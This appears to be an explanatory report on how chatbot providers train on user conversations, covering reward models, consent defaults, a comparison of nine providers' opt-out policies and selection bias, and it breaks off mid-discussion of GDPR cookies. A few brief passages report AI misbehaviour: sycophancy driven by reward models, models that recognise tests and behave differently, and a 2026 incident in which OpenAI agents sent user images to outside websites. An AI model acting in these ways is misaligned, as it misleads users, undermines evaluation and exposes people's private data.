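# Training AI models on user conversations: consent, opt-outs and the effects on alignment

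## What it means to train a model on user conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots store users' conversations and use many of them to train later models. These conversations include the user's typed questions, the chatbot's replies and, depending on the product, photographs, voice recordings and uploaded files. Most large providers use this material for training unless the user turns off the training setting.

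OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google announced in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its chatbot, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users by August. Not all of these people supply training data, since some refuse and others use business accounts that providers leave out by default. The data from the rest can be unusually personal. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a back-and-forth chat can draw out far more about a person than a web form or a search query does.

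### Pretraining and post-training

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and adjust the parameters slightly after each attempt. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model completes it at random, while a trained one predicts "right", "around" or "back". Training changes the parameters rather than saving a stored copy of the text, although models can memorize some passages and reproduce them.

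Pretraining alone does not produce a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through post-training, answers in two sentences.

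This change happens in post-training, a later stage that Lambert divides into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning gives the model examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate word by word. Preference fine-tuning teaches the model which of several whole answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. A letter of complaint or advice about a quarrel has no single correct answer to check against, so everyday conversations are relevant mainly to instruction and preference fine-tuning. OpenAI lists its users, the public internet, commercial partners and paid trainers as sources of information for its models, but does not specify a single stage in which it uses conversations.

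### The reward model

The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human judgements can therefore guide training on a much larger number of answers that no person reads.

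The standard reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula simplifies to

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

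Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all recorded comparisons. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the penalty is about 2.13, and the parameters move further.

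The score is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert stresses that a chatbot can over-optimize it, meaning that the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. Developers therefore usually keep the chatbot close to its starting point during training. Pooling people's judgements creates another problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that comparisons from many evaluators do not add up to a neutral "human preference". Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a question and 40% prefer long ones. The fitted model gives short answers a lead of about 0.4 points, and a chatbot trained to maximize the score will tend to give everyone short answers. Who is in the pool of raters, and who has left it, therefore affects how the chatbot behaves for everyone else.

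### Five uses of one conversation

"Using your data to improve our models" can refer to several different operations, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Dana, who has a personal account with a chatbot, asks for a letter to her landlord about mould in her son's bedroom. She gives the address and says that her son has asthma and that she could strangle the landlord. The chatbot offers two drafts side by side. Dana picks the shorter one, corrects a date in it and leaves.

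The company can train the chatbot on the text. It adds Dana's request and the corrected letter to a post-training dataset, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar letters more likely after similar requests. Every later user gets the changed model, though the change may be small.

The company can also train a reward model on Dana's reaction, using a comparison that marks the short draft as the chosen answer and the long one as the rejected answer. Her words still enter the training data, because a reward model scores an answer together with the request that prompted it. Picking a draft is explicit feedback, which she gives on purpose, while her correction of the date is implicit feedback, which the company has to infer from what she did next.

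A third possibility is a safety classifier, a separate model that sorts conversations into permitted and forbidden. An automatic scan picks out the sentence about strangling, a reviewer marks it as harmless anger, and the labelled example helps the classifier tell venting from a threat. The chatbot itself is not trained on this example. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, made this distinction in 2024. It could use flagged chats to improve its abuse detection but not its models, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024).

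The company can use the conversation to test an unreleased model. It deletes the old drafts, has the new model answer Dana's request, and checks the resulting letter for errors or misconduct. OpenAI described such a procedure in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which drew on about 1.3 million past conversations. The test does not change the new model, though the developers may train it further based on what they find.

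Finally, the company can personalize its replies to Dana. A memory feature stores the fact that her son has asthma and gives it to the chatbot when she asks about holiday flats a month later. This doesn't change the model's parameters or anyone else's answers.

A training setting governs only part of this list. According to OpenAI's help pages, its consumer settings put model improvement under data controls and memory under personalization, so a user can refuse one and keep the other. For its testing procedure, the company used only conversations from people who allow model improvement. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists a safety flag as a separate ground from the user's permission for using a conversation, and that use may include training models for its safeguards team. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the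 policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that on at least two of them, a single click on thumbs up or thumbs down overrides the user's refusal for the entire conversation. A user who has switched training off may well not expect a rating to switch it back on for that conversation.

The opt-out setting can also determine which of a company's internal systems receive copies of a conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images that users had put into ChatGPT. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that the images came from users who had not opted out of training.

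### Why real conversations might matter for alignment

Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend and what is good for its users and others. Developers cannot predict every request that a billion people will make, and they have only a partial idea of which answers will help. Conversations contain both the requests and some evidence of how users received the answers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content makes models more accurate and improves their "general capabilities and safety". The page gives no measurements, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the claim.

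Another argument for using user conversations is that they make better tests. Researchers at OpenAI observe that handwritten test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognize them as tests and behave differently. A test author would be unlikely to write Dana's muddled, angry message about mould, and a model has little reason to take it for a test.

However, people's reactions are an imperfect guide to their interests. The shorter draft Dana chose may have been the better letter or only quicker to read, and she would not have known if it left out a legal deadline. A reward model trained on many such choices can push a chatbot towards sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth or their interests. The two halves of the definition of alignment can also conflict, since a developer may intend people to return to a product often, which may not be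 good for them.

The case for using conversations depends on what they are used for. To check whether a new model invents legal deadlines, a company needs realistic requests to test it on, but it does not need to train the model on users' conversations.

### Consent, storage and access

Under an opt-in arrangement, a company trains on a conversation only if the user has agreed beforehand, while under an opt-out arrangement it trains unless the user has refused. The choice can be worded identically in both cases, but only the opt-out arrangement includes people who never open the settings page. Refusing usually applies only to later conversations. For example, turning off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting covers new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

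Whether training is opt-out or opt-in depends largely on the type of account. Consumer accounts, free or paid, belong to individuals and are mostly opt-out. Business accounts belong to organizations, as does most access through an API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API unless the organization opts in. An employee who pastes the same contract into a personal account and a company account therefore places it under opposite defaults. Paying for a subscription does not in itself change the default, because ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans are consumer accounts.

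Retention is the length of time a company keeps a conversation. It is separate from training, because a provider may store a chat that it never trains on, for instance to investigate abuse. King and colleagues found that some developers keep chat data indefinitely.

Human review means that employees or contractors read real conversations and rate them. All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to do this. OpenAI says authorized people may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons.

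De-identification is the removal of names and other identifying details. Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat, and applies tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. The filtering is harder, because Dana's letter would still contain her address and her son's illness after the link was cut, and a filter has to find both. De-identification can also mean that a user can no longer have a conversation deleted. OpenAI deletes the chats a user clears within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

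### How opt-out became the norm

AI developers' current policies on training with user conversations took shape in under three years. On 1 March 2023, after criticism from developers and users, OpenAI stopped training on API data unless the customer opted in, according to *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*. It still trained on consumer chats by default, but a few weeks after Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT, it let users turn off their chat history, which also kept new chats out of training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) dates this change to 25 April 2023. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* presented the switch as easier than the existing opt-out process, but users who turned it off lost the record of their conversations. OpenAI later let users refuse training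 and keep their history, but only if they found the option and made a specific request. ChatGPT did not offer this as an ordinary setting until late April 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*. Anthropic changed its policy later. Until 28 August 2025, it used consumer chats for training only when users sent feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). By that October, Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that all six leading US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) trained on user chats by default. Only some of them let users opt out.

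## What each provider's training setting covers

Most large chatbot providers let consumers opt out of having their conversations used for training, but what the opt-out covers varies by provider. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. James (2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Someone who turns off training in two of these tools may still have different parts of their conversations stored, read or used by each.

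### Nine providers compared

The table below relies mainly on the companies' own notices and help pages for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, chiefly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The entries for Meta and Amazon, and most of those on minors, come from King and colleagues, who read the policies in force in May 2025. Liu, Huang and colleagues examined the documents of xAI and DeepSeek in January 2026 for *What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (2026). *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers the French company Mistral. The entries on human review for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek come from Christakis's comparison.

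The date in the first column applies to the whole row unless a cell has its own date. A dash means there is no dated entry for that point.

| Provider and date | Default for consumer chats | Can users refuse? | Retention | Human review | Minors | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT), Nov 2026 | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions (Dec 2026) | Yes, by staff and contractors (Dec 2026) | From age 13 (May 2025); a parent may control the setting on a linked teen account (Aug 2026) | Off unless the organization opts in |
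| Google (Gemini), Oct 2026 | On (May 2025) | Yes, by turning off Keep activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours after a refusal; up to three years for reviewed chats | Yes; for protection even after a refusal | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in (May 2025) | Separate terms may apply |
| Anthropic (Claude), Oct 2025 | On | Yes | Five years; 30 days after a refusal | Right reserved (2026) | Adults only (May 2025) | Off unless the customer sends feedback or agrees |
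| Microsoft (Copilot), undated help pages | On (May 2025) | Yes | 18 months by default | — | No training on signed-in users under 18 (May 2025) | Separate enterprise terms |
| Meta (Meta AI), May 2025 | On | No clear route | No fixed limit | Contractors have read chats (2025) | From age 13, with no separate training rule | — |
| Amazon (Nova), May 2025 | On | No route specified | Indefinite for some chats | Right reserved | Unclear | — |
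| xAI (Grok), Jan 2026 | On | Yes | — | Right reserved (2026) | — | — |
| DeepSeek, Jan 2026 | On | Yes | — | Right reserved (2026) | — | Policy excludes apps that others build on its platform (July 2025) |
| Mistral, May 2025 | On for the free tier, off for paid tiers | Yes | — | — | — | Off on paid tiers |

Mistral is the only one of the nine that ties the default to payment.

The main rules have changed little since August 2026. Google revised its notice on 13 October but kept the training rule, the 72-hour storage and the three-year limit from its summer version. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, recorded an Anthropic revision, effective 10 September, that mainly concerned disclosures to users in South Korea. By November, OpenAI had listed an exception for some security work; this exception does not appear on the August version of its main training page.

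### What a refusal leaves out at OpenAI

OpenAI's broadest exception applies to feedback. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, not only the rated answer. If Dana, the tenant from the earlier example, has switched training off but gives the corrected letter a thumbs up, OpenAI may also train on her address, the mention of her son's asthma and her remark about strangling the landlord.

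OpenAI mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down only as examples of feedback, so it is unclear whether choosing between two answers also counts. Liu and colleagues paraphrase a post by a Reddit user who had disabled training but still received requests to pick the better of two answers, and who asked what happened to those choices.

Some OpenAI products and features have separate training settings. Voice mode has one, as does Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex setting, "Include environments", controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the environments in which the agent works. Neither the ChatGPT setting nor a request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes it. In March 2026, OpenAI said that opting out through the portal did cover Sora, its video generator, although the ChatGPT setting did not.

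The security exception applies to Trusted Access, a group of programs for more sensitive work. OpenAI may use content from personal-account sessions in one of these programs, Daybreak, to improve its models even if the user has switched training off. The company says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. That is a plausible reason to study these sessions, but they are also likely to contain material that a security researcher would want to keep confidential. The user's ordinary setting still applies outside these sessions.

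When people use ChatGPT without signing in, the browser stores their training choice, so they have to opt out again if they switch browsers. Instead of changing the setting, people can use temporary chats, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which follows the account's training setting.

### What a refusal leaves out at Google

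One Gemini setting, Keep activity, controls both training and chat history, and it is on by default. While it is on, Google may train on typed chats, uploaded files and transcripts of spoken conversations. Google does not train on audio recordings, or on video and screens shared in Gemini Live, unless the user opts in.

Users who turn off Gemini's training setting lose more features than those who refuse training at OpenAI, which separated training from chat history in 2024. New Gemini chats no longer appear in the history, and the chatbot cannot use Google Workspace apps such as email or carry out tasks in a remote browser. Someone who relies on these features has to accept training to keep them, or use temporary chats for anything private.

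After a user opts out of training, Google still stores each chat with their account for 72 hours. It uses chats from the last 24 hours as context for new replies and keeps the rest available in case of a system failure. It also uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, and employees or contractors may read them for this purpose even though Google does not use them for training.

Opting out does not withdraw chats that reviewers have already received. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer, and may keep the reviewed copy for up to three years. Deleting the chat does not remove that copy, because it is no longer linked to the account.

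Google collects more data with user feedback than OpenAI does. When a user whose Keep activity setting is off submits feedback, Google collects that person's last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. A complaint about a recipe could therefore also send Google a medical question from the same morning. Trained teams review the material, and Google may use it to develop its products and machine-learning technologies.

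Google's notice also contains an exception that a user could easily miss. Gemini's settings do not control whether Google processes chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". Elsewhere in the notice, Google promises not to train AI models on chats held while Keep activity is off, unless the user gives feedback. Both statements can be true if Google keeps the anonymized data out of training, or if it no longer regards that data as the user's chat. The notice does not make clear which is the case.

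### What a refusal leaves out elsewhere

Anthropic can use a conversation flagged for safety whatever the user's training setting, but the limits of that use are not entirely clear. Tao and colleagues read an earlier version of the policy broadly, reporting that flagged conversations will go into model training. The current wording is more limited, but it does not plainly rule out using flagged text to train the models behind Claude. It lists the flag among the conditions under which Anthropic will use chats, "including to improve our models", and then describes the safety purpose. An automatic scan might flag Dana's remark about her landlord, and her training setting would not prevent this.

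Ratings are another exception. When a Claude user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google combines feedback with the user's last 24 hours of chats, but Anthropic does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, though passages that the user copies into the chat may be included.

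Microsoft offers separate switches for training, personalization and advertising in Copilot, so turning one off doesn't change the others. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) explained why the company was starting to train on consumer data. It expected real conversations to be more varied than its other training data and to teach its models colloquial phrases and local references. It also wanted to learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it planned to use its advertising segments to learn what consumers find interesting, which has little to do with alignment.

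By May 2025, Microsoft had excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and said it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from the rest. Of the six companies King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft had policies that described removing specific kinds of personal data from what users type.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic's restraint with consumer data had set it apart from other providers, perhaps deliberately. It trained on a user's chats only with explicit permission, which could include sending feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* had set the default retention period at 30 days.

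On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when those accounts were used with its coding tool, Claude Code. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. The window had a large Accept button and a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked Accept without touching the switch therefore agreed to both the new terms and the use of their chats for training, with immediate effect.

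Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide. It then extended the deadline to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After the deadline, users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions.

Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training and kept it at 30 days for those who refused. The training setting therefore also determines how long Anthropic holds a Claude user's conversations and how long they could be exposed in a breach. Users can still delete individual conversations, which keeps them out of future training.

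Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The data would improve later models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and it would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The longer retention period would support both improvements.

The second reason is more specific than the general claim that user data makes models safer, but it does not fully explain why the change is so broad. Anthropic could already use flagged chats to improve its abuse detection. Ordinary chats might also help, because a classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones to raise fewer false alarms. But a sample of ordinary chats might be enough, and the new terms also allow Anthropic to train Claude itself on users' chats.

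Observers disputed Anthropic's description of the change more than the facts. Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, wrote that the company would train on chats unless users opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, likewise called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out, and noted that such arrangements had raised concerns about user agency. Anthropic required existing users to respond, which most opt-out arrangements do not. But because the switch was already on, the quickest response counted as permission. A window with two equal buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse, would have required a decision without favouring either answer.

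Consent was the subject of 75 of the 587 privacy concerns (about 13%) that Liu and colleagues collected from the Claude community on Reddit, compared with 3% for the two ChatGPT and OpenAI communities. The new terms may explain part of the difference, since the collection covered the year to January 2026, but Liu and colleagues connect it to consent when Claude acts autonomously.

Later revisions have kept this choice. When Anthropic updated its policy in July 2026, mostly to describe connected apps, age checks and multi-step tasks, it repeated that users can control whether their conversations are used to improve its models.

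### Why business customers get the opposite default

King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which business accounts get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it. The reason is partly legal. Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its commercial users, meaning it handles personal data on the customer's behalf rather than for its own purposes. A hospital or law firm that uses such a service remains responsible for its patients' or clients' information. If the provider trained its general models on those records, it would be pursuing its own purpose, which fits poorly with the role of a processor.

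Businesses also have secrets to protect and more power to insist on protection. Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after staff uploaded sensitive source code, an incident that both Tao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite. An organization buying thousands of accounts can make a ban on training a condition of the purchase, while an individual can only use the settings on offer or leave. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in 2023 after criticism from developers, so commercial pressure probably played a part.

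The business default has exceptions. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from a commercial account when the customer sends feedback through the thumbs button or otherwise gives permission, and it keeps the feedback for up to five years. An employer that wants to keep all of its material out of training therefore has to consider its employees' ratings as well as its contract. At OpenAI, organizations can choose to share API inputs and outputs, feedback, and the data they use for evaluation and fine-tuning. They can do this for a single project or the whole organization, and can reverse the choice later.

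Coding tools can fall into either tier, because the rule depends on the account, not the kind of work. Claude Code is subject to the consumer terms when a programmer signs in with a Free, Pro or Max account, and to the commercial terms under Claude for Work or the API. OpenAI may train on Codex content from individual accounts, but by default it does not train on content from ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspaces. A freelance programmer who works on a client's code with a personal subscription is therefore under the consumer default, even if the client's staff use the same tool under a business contract. For Codex, the freelancer also has to check the separate setting for environments.

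### What researchers found in the policies

King and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the six large US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following its links, and opening accounts to find the notices that new users see. They labelled each relevant provision by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, with some from European law and new ones for AI training. For each document, one team member did the labelling and another checked it.

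The study is best known for finding that all six companies train on chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot's interface that Amazon might review and retain users' interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". When a company said it "may" train on some kind of data, the researchers assumed that it did unless it stated otherwise. That assumption is a reasonable precaution for someone deciding what to type, but it could overstate how much of the data companies use.

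King and colleagues concluded that every developer appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also had no general time limit for at least some chats. Meta said it kept information for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own and others' interests, so users cannot tell when their information will be deleted.

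Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Google did so for teenagers who opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did too, because they accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them. The inference is weakest for Amazon, since the study's summary table lists it as not allowing teenagers' accounts while the text says that it does. Anthropic barred minors but did not verify age at sign-up. OpenAI has since said that parents can manage the training setting on linked teen accounts, but this does not by itself exclude teenagers' conversations.

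Some companies also combined chats with data from their other products. Microsoft listed its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements as sources for AI training. Meta included posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not private messages. People who opt out of having their chats used may therefore still leave much other personal data available to the same company.

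A study of policies can show what companies have told users and what rights they have reserved, but not which conversations enter a training run, how well a filter removes addresses, or whether a company honors its own training setting. The policies also change. For example, King and colleagues found that Google's general policy offered only an unclear way to refuse training, while Google's current notice for Gemini explains the effect of the Keep activity setting in detail.

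Tao and colleagues studied how AI providers' privacy policies change over time, using 74 versions of the policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They used a program to match the sentences of each version with those of the next, then sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by subject. Companies often changed their policies when they launched products, and also after regulators acted, though usually with a delay. Some edits weakened a commitment. Mistral, for example, had said it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of material from the internet, and later changed this to "good practices".

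The policies averaged 3,346 words, 54% more than ordinary software policies in 2019. Their median reading level in 2025 was US school grade 15.7, equivalent to the later years of college, compared with 13.2 for ordinary software in 2019. About 75% of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", compared with 72% for ordinary software in 2021. This difference is small and the samples come from different years, so it is weak evidence that AI companies write more vaguely than others. The evidence that their policies are longer is stronger, although ordinary policies may also have grown since 2019.

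Where the companies put the information matters more to someone trying to refuse training. Tao and colleagues checked the latest policies of nine of the providers and marked only OpenAI's and Mistral's as describing an opt-out from training. A few months later, Liu and colleagues also read help pages and other supplementary documents, and found opt-outs at all five providers they studied (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek). Some companies may have introduced the option in between, but others had probably described it outside the main policy.

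Liu and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to extract 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 threads in seven Reddit communities. They then had the model compare these concerns with 33 policy documents, and it identified 3,137 gaps. In about half of these (50.2%), the policy was vague or did not address the concern. In the rest, the policy did address it, but the user did not know this or did not believe the company.

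For model training, by contrast, 149 of the 248 gaps in the study's results (60%) arose because users did not know about an answer that existed. One user avoided DeepSeek's browser version because they believed opting out was impossible. Vague wording was a larger problem for retention, which accounted for nearly half of the cases where a policy lacked detail. Better notices could therefore help people find the training setting, but they would not tell people how long a company keeps a chat unless the company first committed to a period.

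These figures describe active discussions on Reddit, not chatbot users in general, and the split into halves is approximate because the model's classification is imperfect. Human experts accepted 92% of a sample of the model's findings on gaps after reviewing its reasoning. When experts labelled threads independently, the model agreed with them less on the type of gap, scoring 75% on a measure that counts both missed and false cases.

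Liu and colleagues also found a few reports that a company's systems did not match its policy. One ChatGPT user had kept the training setting off for more than a year, then inspected the data that the settings page loaded in the browser and found a field that marked training use as "permitted". Switching the setting on and off did not change the value. The field may have had another function, and the researchers could not check how OpenAI treated the account. To find out, an auditor would need access to the company's systems to trace whether conversations from accounts with training switched off reached a training dataset.

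## How many users opt out, and how their absence skews the data

No major provider appears to have published the share of its users who opt out of training. Without that figure, it is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the resulting selection bias is, meaning the error that arises when the people whose data a company keeps differ from those whose data is missing. The size of the bias depends on how many people opt out and how different they are from those who don't.

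*How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers consumer use from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, using what they call a representative sample. The study excludes business accounts, education accounts, people under 18 and people who were not signed in, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out. In a follow-up dataset of 1.8 million conversations from July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI also left out everyone who had opted out of training. That dataset therefore describes people whose conversations OpenAI may train on better than it describes everyone who uses ChatGPT.

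*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) gives some evidence about why people leave training on. It reports interviews with ChatGPT users conducted when turning off training in the settings also turned off chat history. Some participants left training on to keep their history. They could have opted out and kept their history by submitting a form, but the link to it was in a help article, and one participant assumed that a form so hard to find would also be complicated. Another thought that paying for ChatGPT should have been enough to keep their conversations out of training. Several expected to be able to exclude single conversations, as with a browser's private mode. These particular obstacles have since gone, but the interviews still show that a user who leaves training on has not necessarily agreed to it.

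### How much the default decides

The best measurement of how defaults affect consent comes from medicine, where researchers often need permission to reuse patients' records. This is only an analogy, because a patient answering a hospital is in a different position from someone using a company's chatbot. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent for this reuse. Only one, an Australian trial published by Berry and colleagues in 2012, compared opt-in and opt-out directly.

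Berry's team wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records to look for side effects. They wrote to 1,129 mothers, whom they randomly assigned to two groups. Mothers in the opt-in group had to reply to take part, and 21% did. Those in the opt-out group were included unless they declined, and 4.4% declined, which left 95.6% in the study.

Because the assignment was random, the two groups probably held much the same views. About a fifth of mothers were willing to reply to join, and fewer than one in twenty to stay out. The other three quarters kept whichever default they were given. Some may have had no strong view, and others may never have opened the letter.

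The only other opt-out study in the review found a similar refusal rate, 3.2% of 2,463 patients at an American hospital. Reminders had raised it from 2.7%. Rates of 3% or 4% should not be treated as estimates for chatbots, because a mother who received a paediatrician's letter about vaccine safety had reasons to trust the request that a ChatGPT user may not have, and the research had a clearer public benefit.

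Agreement also varied greatly with how researchers asked. It ranged from 18.6% to 99% across the opt-in studies, and the 84% average depends heavily on a few very large ones. When researchers asked by post, 56.5% of people agreed, compared with 85.5% when someone asked in person or by telephone and 90.3% when the question was part of registration or intake. These figures come from different studies of different patients, so the method of asking may not explain the whole gap. But they suggest that one AI provider's opt-out rate could be a poor guide to another's. Anthropic showed every existing user its switch in a pop-up window, while other providers leave theirs on a settings page that many people never open.

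A default has less influence when taking part requires effort. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomized trial in which patients with angina, a type of chest pain, had to attend a clinic. Attendance was 38% under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Those who attended under opt-out were in poorer health than those who attended under opt-in, so the default changed the makeup of the sample as well as its size. Supplying training data takes no effort once a person is using a chatbot, so the vaccination trial is the closer comparison.

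### Who refuses

In the vaccination trial's opt-in group, the mothers who agreed were older, better educated and richer than those who did not. Mothers with a university degree were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. In the opt-out group, Berry's team found no significant differences in age, education or income. De Man and colleagues take this result and the other opt-out study as a sign that opt-out samples are more representative.

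The sample is probably representative, but the absence of significant differences is weak evidence for this. Only 25 mothers opted out, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. A better reason is that leaving 25 people out of 565 cannot change most averages by much, however unusual those people are.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict. Across the opt-in studies, de Man and colleagues conclude that people who consent are more often male, better off and healthier, though several of these findings rest on one or two studies each. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009), an earlier review, covered 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% agreed to the use of their records. It found many differences between participants and non-participants, but no consistent direction.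 All six studies that measured health found a difference. In two, participants were less disabled than non-participants, while in two others they had more disability or illness.

More recent work has compared the medical outcomes of people who consent and people who don't, rather than just their age or income. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,202 men who were due to have a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. An ethics board had let the researchers read all of the men's records without written consent. The hospital also asked the men to join another study that required written consent, and 56% agreed. Biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who agreed and 69% of those who did not. A study of only the men who agreed would have underestimated the cancer rate for the whole group, which was 63%.

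The men were asked to consent to a blood sample and questionnaires as well as the use of their records, so some who declined may have had no objection to sharing data. The result still shows that people's decision to take part can depend on what a researcher wants to measure. Chatbot users might similarly opt out because of what they talk about. Someone discussing an abusive partner or an unreported crime has more reason to switch training off than someone asking for recipes.

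### Who disappeared from web data

The closest commercial parallel to chatbots is cookies, small files that let a company recognize a browser when it returns. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, required companies to get people's consent before tracking them with cookies. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) studied an advertising company that predicted whether visitors to travel websites would buy something. The paper compared changes in major European countries with changes in countries where the law did not apply.

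The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5%. This is not the share of people who refused, because some websites did not comply with the law, one person can produce many cookies, and publicity about the law may have made people more cautious for a while.

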